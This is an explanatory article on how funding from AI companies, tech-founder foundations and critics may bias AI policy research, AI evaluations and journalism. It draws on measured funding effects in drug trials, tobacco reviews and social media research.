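# Who pays for AI policy research and journalism, and whether the money biases them

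## How money can influence research and reporting

Much of the money for research and journalism about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people with a stake in the conclusions. AI companies pay academics, policy institutes and outside testers. Foundations funded by technology founders and investors also pay for such work, as do donors who want the industry restrained. The worry in each case is that funders will get the conclusions they want. Social scientists have studied this possibility since the mid-1980s, mainly in medicine. Most of the known ways that money influences conclusions do not require anyone to lie.

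### Who does the work and who pays for it

A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and tries to shape it through reports, briefings and comments to the press. Think tanks charge no tuition and have little to sell, so most of them depend on gifts, grants and contracts.

Safety evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and check developers' claims about their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence of method. Some evaluators are nonprofits or private firms, and others are public bodies, which cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation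 independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. They add that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests and continue its work over time.

The Institute for Nonprofit News is a network of more than 400 outlets. Its members got 48% of their 2025 revenue from foundations, 33% from individual donors, and 17% from advertising, subscriptions, events and other earnings (Holcomb 2026, *Revenue & Expenses*). Commercial newspapers also accept grants.

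Funders fall into three groups. The first is AI companies, which provide fees, grants, fellowships and sponsorship, or computing credits and early access to models. The second is foundations whose donors made their money by founding or investing in technology companies. A few of these donors still own shares in AI developers. A grant from such a foundation can create an indirect tie, which is a link to a company through a donor, investor or former employer rather than a direct payment. The third is donors who oppose the industry or want governments to restrain it. These groups overlap, since a donor can own part of an AI company and also fund work that criticises AI companies.

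### Conflicts of interest and funding effects

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a US guide for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The secondary interest might be income or career, and the primary one might be the integrity of research. On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the person gives way to it. The definition leaves out motives because readers and patients usually cannot tell what motivated a researcher, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore describes their situation without accusing them of wrongdoing.

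The committee concentrated on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, not because it thought money more corrupting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI evaluators. According to the paper, disclosure and recusal can manage their financial conflicts, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. The distinction matters for funding from the industry's critics, who usually have no profit at stake but may have strong convictions.

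A funding effect is a measured difference in conclusions between work paid for by an interested party and comparable work that is not. *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) traces the idea to comparisons of commercially and non-commercially sponsored drug studies, in which outcomes varied with the source of the money. Several different mechanisms can produce this correlation.

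### Routes from money to conclusions

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how technology companies can influence the science about their own products. They point out that evidence-based regulation depends on somebody suspecting a harm, researchers establishing its cause, and others working out a remedy and what it would cost. A company can intervene at every step. The article argues from documented cases, most of them about social media and many about Meta, so it shows that these routes of influence exist but not how common they are. Foundations including the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the work.

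The most obvious way for a funder to influence research is to give researchers direct instructions. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had deleted and edited evidence of risks to children in its virtual-reality products. They also said that company lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A researcher who changes a finding on a funder's orders is deceiving readers, and such orders tend to leave evidence in emails.

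A review right lets a funder or data provider see, delay or approve work before publication. It can be legitimate, because evaluators working inside an AI company may come across trade secrets or security flaws. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend a narrow version in which the developer may redact sensitive information, but the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers if a redaction affects the conclusions. Companies can also control research well before publication. When Meta worked with academics on a study of the 2020 US election, Meta's approval was required for every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

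Funders appear to rarely review journalism before it is published. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed US newsrooms and 129 organisations that fund them. Among nonprofit newsrooms, 92% said that funders never saw the work they had paid for before publication, but only about two-thirds of funders said the same. The gap does not necessarily mean that anyone misreported, because the two groups were not matched and a funder with many grantees could not answer "never" if it had seen even one grantee's work early. About seven in ten newsrooms said they never changed content in response to a funder. Several journalism funders paid for the survey.

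Influence through study design is harder to see. A researcher must decide what to measure, in whom, for how long, and how strong the evidence must be before a result counts. Many experiments on social media ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks. If harm builds up over years, a short break may not reverse it, and the study will find little effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the statistical standards in different papers. Researchers at Meta once accepted a p-value below 0.1 as evidence that Facebook use improved well-being. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, so a higher cut-off is more lenient.) In the 2020 election study, people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of tests, and the researchers treated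 the result as not significant. The correction is good practice, and the two papers are 14 years apart. The comparison shows that a study's conclusion can depend on the threshold, but it cannot show that anyone set a threshold to please Meta.

Selective publication can mislead even when every published paper is true. Meta has published work linking Facebook to longer life, support in grief and higher voter turnout. Its staff reported that banning certain hate groups' accounts reduced hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that some of Meta's other measures against hate speech failed, but they know of no published Meta research on such failures. Outsiders cannot check, because company scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish.

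An agenda effect is influence over which questions people study or report, rather than over the answers. Coca-Cola paid for research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity does contribute, but focusing on it draws attention away from sugar. Similarly, Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing falsehoods. These studies focused more on users' behaviour than on the platforms' design. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues more generally that one company can shape a field's agenda by paying academics to work in particular directions.

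Restricted grants, which are for a named project or subject, influence the choice of subject almost by design, while general support leaves that choice to the recipient, who may spend the money freely. Of the funders that Preston and colleagues surveyed, 74% paid for journalism on a specific topic or problem, and 57% had paid for news in areas where they were also trying to change policy or public behaviour. Ferrucci and Nelson interviewed 40 people at nonprofit newsrooms and foundations. In the Columbia Journalism Review, they compare the influence of foundations to that of advertisers in the twentieth century, except that foundation grants often come with an assumption of some editorial influence from the start. Nieman Lab (2020), reporting on their study, contrasts this with the older example of a car dealer who uses an advertising budget to scare a newspaper off a story. A foundation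 can pay for the coverage it wants, so it seldom needs to threaten anyone.

Self-censorship means avoiding a topic or softening a finding for fear of displeasing a funder. Because no one gives an order, it may leave no evidence. Avoiding a topic isn't lying, though softening a finding does mislead readers a little.

Access dependence, meaning reliance on a company for data, models or interviews that it can withhold, puts similar pressure on people who receive no money. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data. After several papers had appeared, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that this was deliberate. AI evaluators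 are in a comparable position, because the developer owns the model they want to test. In a study of who controls the resources for evaluation, Adan and colleagues treated a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for as long as it ran, but treated a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider could withdraw them.

### Selection by funding

Selection by funding is the bias that arises when funders support people who already hold convenient views or use convenient methods, without asking anyone to change. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper on whether a product causes harm. Half use method A, which finds harm 70% of the time, and half use method B, which finds it 30% of the time. On average, 50 of the 100 papers will find harm. If a company then gives the method B researchers enough money to write two papers each, the average becomes 65 out of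 150, or about 43%.

| | Papers before | Finding harm | Papers after | Finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| Method B | 50 | 15 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 150 | 65 (about 43%) |

The share of papers that find harm falls from 50% to about 43%, though nobody has changed a view or altered a result. If a donor who opposes the company doubles the output of the method A researchers instead, the share rises to about 57%. Neither figure is evidence of which method is better. If method B is sounder, the company's money has improved the literature, even though the company chose that method because it was convenient.

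Comparing the company's grantees with other researchers would also appear to show a large funding effect, because 30% of the grantees' papers find harm, compared with 70% of the other researchers' papers, but this gap existed before the company spent any money.

The shift can grow over time. If newcomers learn their methods from established researchers in proportion to the number of papers each group publishes, two-thirds of the next generation will learn method B. If the company keeps doubling the output of researchers who use method B, the share of papers finding harm drops to 38%.

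Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how drug companies influenced research on heart drugs by choosing which scientists to fund. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle began to find signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth held the same views as before he was funded, and he went on to write textbooks and advise the US drug regulator. The quicker measure became standard. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs raised the risk of death, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that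 the drugs killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one with a 50% success rate and the other with 45%. The simulated researchers only want to find the better treatment, and funding affects their beliefs only through the evidence it pays for. A company funds those whose methods favor the worse treatment. The more it spends, the less often the group settles on the better one. If all the researchers use the same method, the company can't select for a favorable one and the effect disappears. An independent funder that rewards the most productive researchers makes the outcome worse, because company money has already made some of them productive. A funder that ignores company-paid work when judging applicants improves the outcome. The model assumes the company knows exactly how each researcher's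 method is biased, which no real funder can know. But published work gives a fair indication, and that seems to have been enough for the drug companies.

### Three questions about any payment

People arguing about funding often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three: whether money was given, whether the work changed, and whether the safeguard against influence worked.

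Grant databases, tax filings, contracts and disclosure statements can show whether money flowed, but these records are often incomplete. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge the company as a funder. These figures suggest that some disclosures are missing, but they can't show how many, because one counts people and the other counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing from the grant.

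A financial tie shows only that money was paid. To find out whether it changed the work, someone has to compare the recipient's positions before and after the payment, or compare the recipient's work with that of similar people who were not paid. Internal documents can also help. Agreement between funder and recipient is weak evidence of influence, because the funder may have picked someone who already agreed. A before-and-after comparison would show no change in Morganroth's positions, yet the money changed cardiology, so the question has to cover the field as well as the person. Funding may affect newsrooms in a similar way. When Preston and colleagues asked outlets why they had accepted money for a specific investigation or series, most answered that the project was already on their list or seemed worthwhile, but a funder could still have decided which of an editor's ideas became a story.

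How well a safeguard works depends partly on which kinds of influence it can stop. A firewall keeps people who give or raise money out of decisions about content. It can block their instructions, but funders still choose whom to fund. Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision or story because of a conflict of interest, works only if somebody recognises the conflict. Disclosure tells readers about a payment or tie so that they can weigh the work accordingly. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, considers disclosure necessary but insufficient, because it labels the scientific record without correcting it and replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias".

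Safeguards can also fail. The academics and Meta staff who studied the 2020 election preregistered their plans, meaning they published them in advance, and cited this as assurance that they had hidden no results. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, it later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study. The journal's reviewers did not know about these measures.

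Bak-Coleman and colleagues would keep some ties between companies and universities, since companies hold data that researchers need. They would have journals enforce disclosure, with retraction as a possible penalty, and require independent ethics approval for company experiments. They also want governments to open company data to outside researchers. For AI evaluation, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, because philanthropic funding has proved unpredictable and too small. A common fund could make evaluators less dependent on any single company, though they would still depend on the industry for their income.

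## Drug-company money and the results of clinical trials

Medicine has the best measurements of the funding effect, mainly because its studies resemble one another. A clinical trial gives one group of patients a treatment and another group a placebo or a rival treatment, then compares the results. Many trials address the same question about the same drug, and most published reports name the funder. Company money is also common. According to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*, 68% of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018 had industry funding, and 47% involved analysts from industry.

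### How researchers measure a funding effect

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers usually choose a field of treatment or a class of drugs, collect trials on it from journals or conference abstracts, sort the trials by funder, and compare the outcomes.

For this comparison, researchers judge whether each trial's results favoured the sponsor's drug over the alternative, and whether its conclusions encourage doctors to use the drug. The two can differ, because authors can find a small or doubtful benefit and still recommend the drug. Ideally, the people making these judgements do not know who paid for the trial. The researchers also rate each trial's methods, in case those of the company trials are worse.

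*Randomised trials in context* summarises a study by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered trials of five classes of drug. Outcomes were favourable in 85% of trials with an industry sponsor, 72% of those with a nonprofit sponsor and 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among the nonprofit trials, the figure was 85% where industry had contributed and 62% where it had not. These large gaps do not show that company money changed any results, because companies and governments may test quite different drugs.

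### The Cochrane review

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. For its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues searched for every paper that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. They found 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, but only some of the papers reported figures that the team could combine.

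| Outcome, company-sponsored studies against others | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favourable conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

A risk ratio is the share of one group with some outcome divided by the share of another group with it. If 60 of every 100 trials without a company sponsor have favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored trials do. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, corresponds to between 70 and 82 trials. If 60 of every 100 trials without a company sponsor also have favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 means that about 80 of every 100 company-sponsored trials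 do.

The interval for the harms figure is so wide that company trials could be much more likely than other trials to report reassuring results on side effects, or much less likely. The last row, on whether conclusions match results, is more informative. If they matched in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 company studies. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when authors interpret their results.

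Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms, but they still wrote that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results and conclusions. Their comparison alone cannot establish that causal claim, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random.

### Why quality checks did not explain the gap

Reviewers can discount the results of a badly run trial, but Lundh and colleagues found that company trials did no worse than others on any of four standard checks for risk of bias. These checks cover whether the order of treatments was random, whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether researchers reported all the outcomes they had measured. Company trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing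 who is receiving which treatment.

The checks look for faults in how a team carried out a trial, but a well-run trial can still favour its sponsor. For example, the company may have compared its drug with a weak rival, which a standard checklist would not count as a fault. Nor can a checklist assess an unpublished trial or correct an enthusiastic conclusion. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard tools could not explain the bias they had found.

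### Likelier winners and weak comparators

A company might get more favourable results because it pays to test drugs that it has good reason to think will work. It might also compare its drug with something easy to outperform. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug.

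The economist Tamar Oostrom tested both explanations in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For instance, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In three trials comparing the two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in one.

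In trials where the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved, on average 47% of patients on the drug and 31% of those on placebo responded to treatment, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, 25% responded on the drug and 23% on placebo, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine compared with placebo is the difference between the two gaps, or 14 points.

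Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the others in its trial, when its own maker was involved. This is 49% of a modest average advantage, not 49 percentage points. The drug was also more likely to be the best in the trial. Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparators, so both usual explanations are partly right, but the 49% is what remained after she held the drugs and comparators constant.

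Oostrom then looked for other causes. Company trials tend to come earlier in a drug's life, when its results may be unusually good, but allowing for this reduced the effect only slightly. Adjusting for dose, length of trial and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness also made little difference to it. She could not measure every difference between the trials, such as whether companies monitored their patients more closely.

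Selective publication explained much more of the sponsorship effect. A company's trial was more likely to be published if the company's drug had done well, and this pattern was weaker for drugs whose makers were not involved. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom took 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them in her data. She then added hypothetical trials modelled on the unpublished ones she had obtained. The sponsorship effect fell by about half under one assumption about how many trials were missing, and by about 90% under another. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the margins of error are wide.

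Other careful comparisons have found smaller effects, or none. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined studies that compare trials within the same meta-analysis. A meta-analysis pools trials of similar treatments for similar patients, so its trials should differ less in other ways. Across 2,725 trials, the researchers found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. A preplanned subgroup analysis separated studies of funding alone from studies of whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. Funding alone made no clear difference, but trials at high risk of funder influence exaggerated benefits by 12% on average (interval 3% to 21%).

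The subgroup result suggests that a funder's control over a trial may matter more than its money, although the researchers say the result needs confirmation. That may come from a larger project, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, which has assembled data on 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them found that company-funded trials exaggerated benefits by roughly 10%. In this database, 35% of the trials did not report who had paid for them.

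These findings differ partly because the studies compared different kinds of trials. Cochrane counted how often company-funded studies had favorable results, regardless of what they tested, so its ratio includes the advantage companies gain by choosing which drug to test and what to compare it with. Comparing similar trials removes some of that advantage and leaves a smaller gap. Oostrom's estimate is larger than the others, but it comes from psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants. The effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

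A null result can also be misleading when the sample is small. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery trials, found that the main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio between those figures is 1.26, almost exactly what Cochrane found. The sample was too small to tell such a difference from chance, so the study does not contradict the larger ones.

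### Review articles on passive smoking

A trial produces new measurements, while a review article weighs existing studies and reaches a verdict, as many think-tank reports do. Writing a review leaves more room for judgement, so funding may influence reviews more than trials.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the researchers hoped to test. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each review's conclusions. The researchers then recorded whether an author was known to have taken tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. They could not rely on the articles for this, because three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their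 funding, according to *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news item about the study.

Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco ties wrote 29 of those 39. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, a tie to the tobacco industry was the only factor that predicted a conclusion of "not harmful". The odds ratio was 88.4, with a very wide confidence interval (16.4 to 476.5).

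Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 90% chance is odds of nine to one. An odds ratio can therefore be far larger than a risk ratio. The BMJ item reported that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which is impossible. Authors without known ties wrote at most 77 of the reviews, and 10 of those, or at least 13%, found no harm. Even if every author with tobacco ties had found no harm, they would have been at most about eight times as likely to do so, which is still a much larger difference than in the drug trials.

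The tobacco industry could have produced this difference by funding scientists who already doubted the danger, but internal documents that companies had to release after lawsuits suggest it did more than that. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting that proposed teams of scientists in several countries to "keep the controversy alive". Lawyers helped choose which projects to fund. Most of the projects had no independent scientific review, and companies backed them for their potential to protect the industry.

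Lisa Bero co-wrote the Cochrane review and several other studies of funding effects. Her tobacco research had support from the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease, neither of which is neutral about smoking. This is a good reason for assessors to work without knowing the authors or the hypothesis, which protects the findings from the researchers' convictions as well as the industry's.

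Poor quality may explain more of the gap in other kinds of review. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues, 2008) rated the quality of drug meta-analyses from 0 to 7. The median was 2.5 for the ten with industry support and 6 for the eighteen with nonprofit support or none. A careful reader could have judged many of the industry-supported reviews to be weak from their methods alone.

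### What 167 studies did not measure

Despite so many comparisons, researchers mostly do not know which financial ties are the most dangerous. In *Evidence for stratified conflicts of interest policies in research contexts*, Graham, Karnes and colleagues examined 167 studies of funding and conflicts of interest in medical research, including the 75 in the Cochrane review. None of the studies had measured whether more money went with more bias. Nearly all treated industry sponsorship as simply present or absent.

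Only 33 of the studies looked separately at authors' personal conflicts of interest, and three of those distinguished between kinds of conflict or ways of disclosing them. About a fifth of the studies of industry funding counted an author's job or other ties as "funding", so the two can't be separated. The most consistent finding was that studies with an author employed by industry had more favourable results.

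Rules on conflicts of interest nevertheless distinguish between payments by size and type. In 2011 the US health department lowered the threshold above which researchers must disclose payments, from $10,000 to $5,000. Graham and colleagues found no research to justify one figure over the other. They also point out that common policies are strict about meals and travel but largely ignore industry grants to whole institutions, where the risks are better documented.

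Seven of the 167 studies did distinguish between kinds of industry sponsor or sponsorship. One of them, covering 542 psychiatric studies, found positive outcomes in 78% of those funded by the drug's manufacturer, 48% of those without industry funding and 28% of those funded by a competitor. The gap between the two industry-funded groups was larger than the gap between either of them and the group without industry funding. Oostrom found a similar pattern. The sponsorship effect was 39% when she compared industry trials with trials that had no company sponsor, and 83% when she compared industry trials with one another.

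### Trial registration

Researchers register a trial in a public database before they recruit patients, so that outsiders can see if the results are never published. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in its members' journals for trials that started in July 2005 or later.

Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after the registration rule came in. It also appeared smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for this was weaker. Registration probably helped, but standards of openness were rising at the same time, and a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to registration.

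Enforcement has been poor. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of the trials covered by the US law complied with it, and that regulators had imposed no fines. Registration also cannot prevent a company from choosing a weak comparator and registering it openly.

### Disclosure forms and payment registers

Journals ask authors to declare their financial ties. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (Graham, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 papers on how such policies work in medicine. Most journals had a policy for authors, but far fewer had one for editors or peer reviewers. Across analyses of whether articles carried the required statement, the median share that did was 33%, with a range of 1% to 100%. Compliance did not clearly improve over time. Nine of the 81 papers had no statement about their own authors' conflicts.

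Outsiders can check the declarations against public payment registers. In the United States, drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors, which are then listed in a database called Open Payments. When researchers compared authors' statements with such registers, a median of 37% matched completely. The highest rates came mostly from groups in which few authors had anything to declare. In one study of doctors who had received at least $1 million from a single maker of orthopaedic devices and had then published in that field, only 15% consistently named the company.

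A register can expose a missing disclosure, but someone has to check it, and journals have to act on the findings. Most of the comparisons using Open Payments could cover only doctors. Graham and colleagues conclude that disclosure does little to reduce the risk of bias, partly because doctors who read a disclosure seldom seem to act on it. They found almost no research on other remedies, so there is little evidence from medicine on whether stronger measures would work better.

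### Disclosure and the adviser

Disclosing a conflict of interest may also change how the person disclosing it behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments on advisers whose interests conflicted with those of the people they advised. Disclosing the conflict could make the advice more biased, and the people receiving it did not discount it enough to compensate.

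The researchers offer two reasons. One is that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice has an incentive to exaggerate more. The other is that an adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to let it bias the advice, which psychologists call moral licensing. The same three researchers examined both reasons further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

A made-up example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave a client worse off. An adviser believes a jar of coins is worth $20 but gains if the client overvalues it. Without disclosure, the adviser says $25 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the adviser says $30 and the client takes off $3 to be safe. The client then values the jar at $27, which is further from the truth than $25.

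Later experiments have given mixed results. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins, but in a market where advisers had to worry about their reputations. They agree that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other work suggests that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm.

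Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the more encouraging experiments are unrealistic. They argue that disclosure works best in a laboratory, when it is unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the objection is reasonable. A researcher whom a company chose for methods that suit it may believe everything in the paper, and a disclosure statement does not help readers tell sincere bias from sound judgement.

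In the laboratory experiments, one person advised another. A scientist who discloses a grant in a journal also faces peer reviewers and rivals, who may limit exaggeration. The results are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they do not show that disclosure statements have made published research worse.

### What AI policy research lacks

Measuring a funding effect takes many studies of the same question. If the true rates were 60% and 76%, as in the Cochrane example, researchers would need about 130 studies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Barnes and Bero could detect an effect with 106 reviews in total because the difference was so large. Think-tank reports on AI seldom address the same question. One may cover export controls on chips and another liability for accidents, so averaging their conclusions would mean little.

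AI policy research also has no agreed measure of a favourable result. In most of Oostrom's antidepressant trials, a patient counted as responding if a standard depression score fell by at least half, usually after about eight weeks. By contrast, a licensing requirement for AI might burden a large developer while also keeping out its smaller competitors, so a report in favour of licensing could help or hurt the company that paid for it.

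Coders can at least classify an article's position. *Conflicts of interest and critiques of the use of systematic reviews* did this for 59 articles about whether governments should use systematic reviews in making policy, and classed 58% as supportive and 42% as critical. But 42% of all 59 articles disclosed neither funding nor conflicts of interest. AI policy has no public register of company payments like Open Payments to fill such gaps, and no register of planned reports that would reveal the ones a funder or author dropped.

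Finding a neutral comparison group may be harder still. Donors who want stricter rules for AI fund many of the reports that companies don't. Comparing those with company-funded reports would be like comparing Wyeth's trials with Eli Lilly's. It could show that the two groups disagree, but not which was further from what a researcher funded by neither would have concluded.

The passive-smoking study is probably the best model, because it addressed one yes-or-no factual question. Researchers could do the same for a question such as whether access to AI models helps untrained people make biological weapons. They would need to collect every review of the evidence, hide the names of authors and funders from the people classifying the conclusions, and trace the funding separately. The reviews Barnes and Bero used took 15 years to accumulate.

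## Company ties in research on social media

Research on social media resembles AI policy research more closely than drug trials do. The companies under study pay for some of the work, employ some of the researchers and hold most of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the people who write, edit and review this research have ties to those companies. The same four researchers had earlier described how technology companies can influence science. Their new study is the field's closest equivalent to the medical comparisons, although it measures ties to companies and not what the research concluded.

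### How the researchers looked for ties

The team searched OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, for papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals that often publish papers the first three reject. They looked for "social media" or the name of a major platform in the title or abstract, then kept a core of papers that cite many of the same sources. This left 295 papers by 1,210 authors. The papers also matter outside universities, since 745 policy documents cite them.

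The researchers recorded every year in which each author worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They called a tie "disclosable" if it fell within the period covered by the journal's policy, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A paper counted if at least one author had a disclosable tie. The tie could be to any of the four companies, so a Google grant would count for a paper about Facebook. The researchers argue that a company has an interest in findings about its competitors, and that general conclusions about social media can affect all of them.

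The evidence came from earlier publications and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. The team checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a second source.

### Undisclosed ties

| Evidence of a company tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A link appears anywhere in the paper | 20% |
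| The researchers found a disclosable tie | 49% |

More than half of the papers with a disclosable tie gave readers no sign of it. Authors explicitly declared no competing interests in 227 papers, but 42% of those papers, about 95, had a disclosable tie. These journals rely on authors to disclose their ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no clear sign that authors have become more likely to do so over time. Authors with ten years of company support were at most slightly more likely to disclose than those with one year.

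Only 21% of authors had a tie, compared with 49% of papers. The share of papers is higher because papers have several authors and some authors write many papers. To see how widely companies spread their support, the researchers added up the years in which each author was funded by or collaborated with each company. Someone who worked with two companies for three years each would have six company-years. The average was 1.27 and the highest was 33, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. The study cannot show whether companies helped these people become prominent or sought them out because they already were.

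Academics who served as editors had more ties than authors did. The researchers identified 80 such editors, who handled 167 of the papers, and 34% of the editors had a tie. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of those papers, and none of the published papers mentioned the ties. Of the papers these editors handled, 11% came from their own current or recent co-authors, which journals normally forbid. Editors without company ties handled none from their co-authors. The 11% is only about six papers, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

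### The 80% estimate

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a company tie. They found that 194 papers, or 66%, had an author or editor with a tie. The estimate is higher because it also accounts for peer reviewers, whom journals seldom name. The researchers could identify 82 reviewers, on 49 papers, and about 30% of those reviewers had a recent tie.

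They then assumed that each of the remaining 101 papers had two anonymous reviewers, each with the same 30% chance of a tie. The chance that neither reviewer has a tie is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so about 51 of these papers would have at least one reviewer with a tie. Adding those to the 194 gives 245 papers, or 83%. The published figure is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with an interval of 74% to 85%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers who agree to be named resemble those who don't, and that one reviewer's ties are unrelated to the other's. Neither assumption matters much. If the true rate among anonymous reviewers were 15%, the total would still be about 75%.

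A bigger difficulty is that Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted ties to industry but drew a conclusion about influence. They write that no more than one paper in five is likely to be free of industry influence. But a reviewer who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft scientist has a tie, and that tie may have had no effect on the paper under review. The share of papers with a tie also rises with the number of people checked per paper. If seven people write, edit and review each paper, and each person independently has a 20% chance of a tie, 79% of papers will have at least one.

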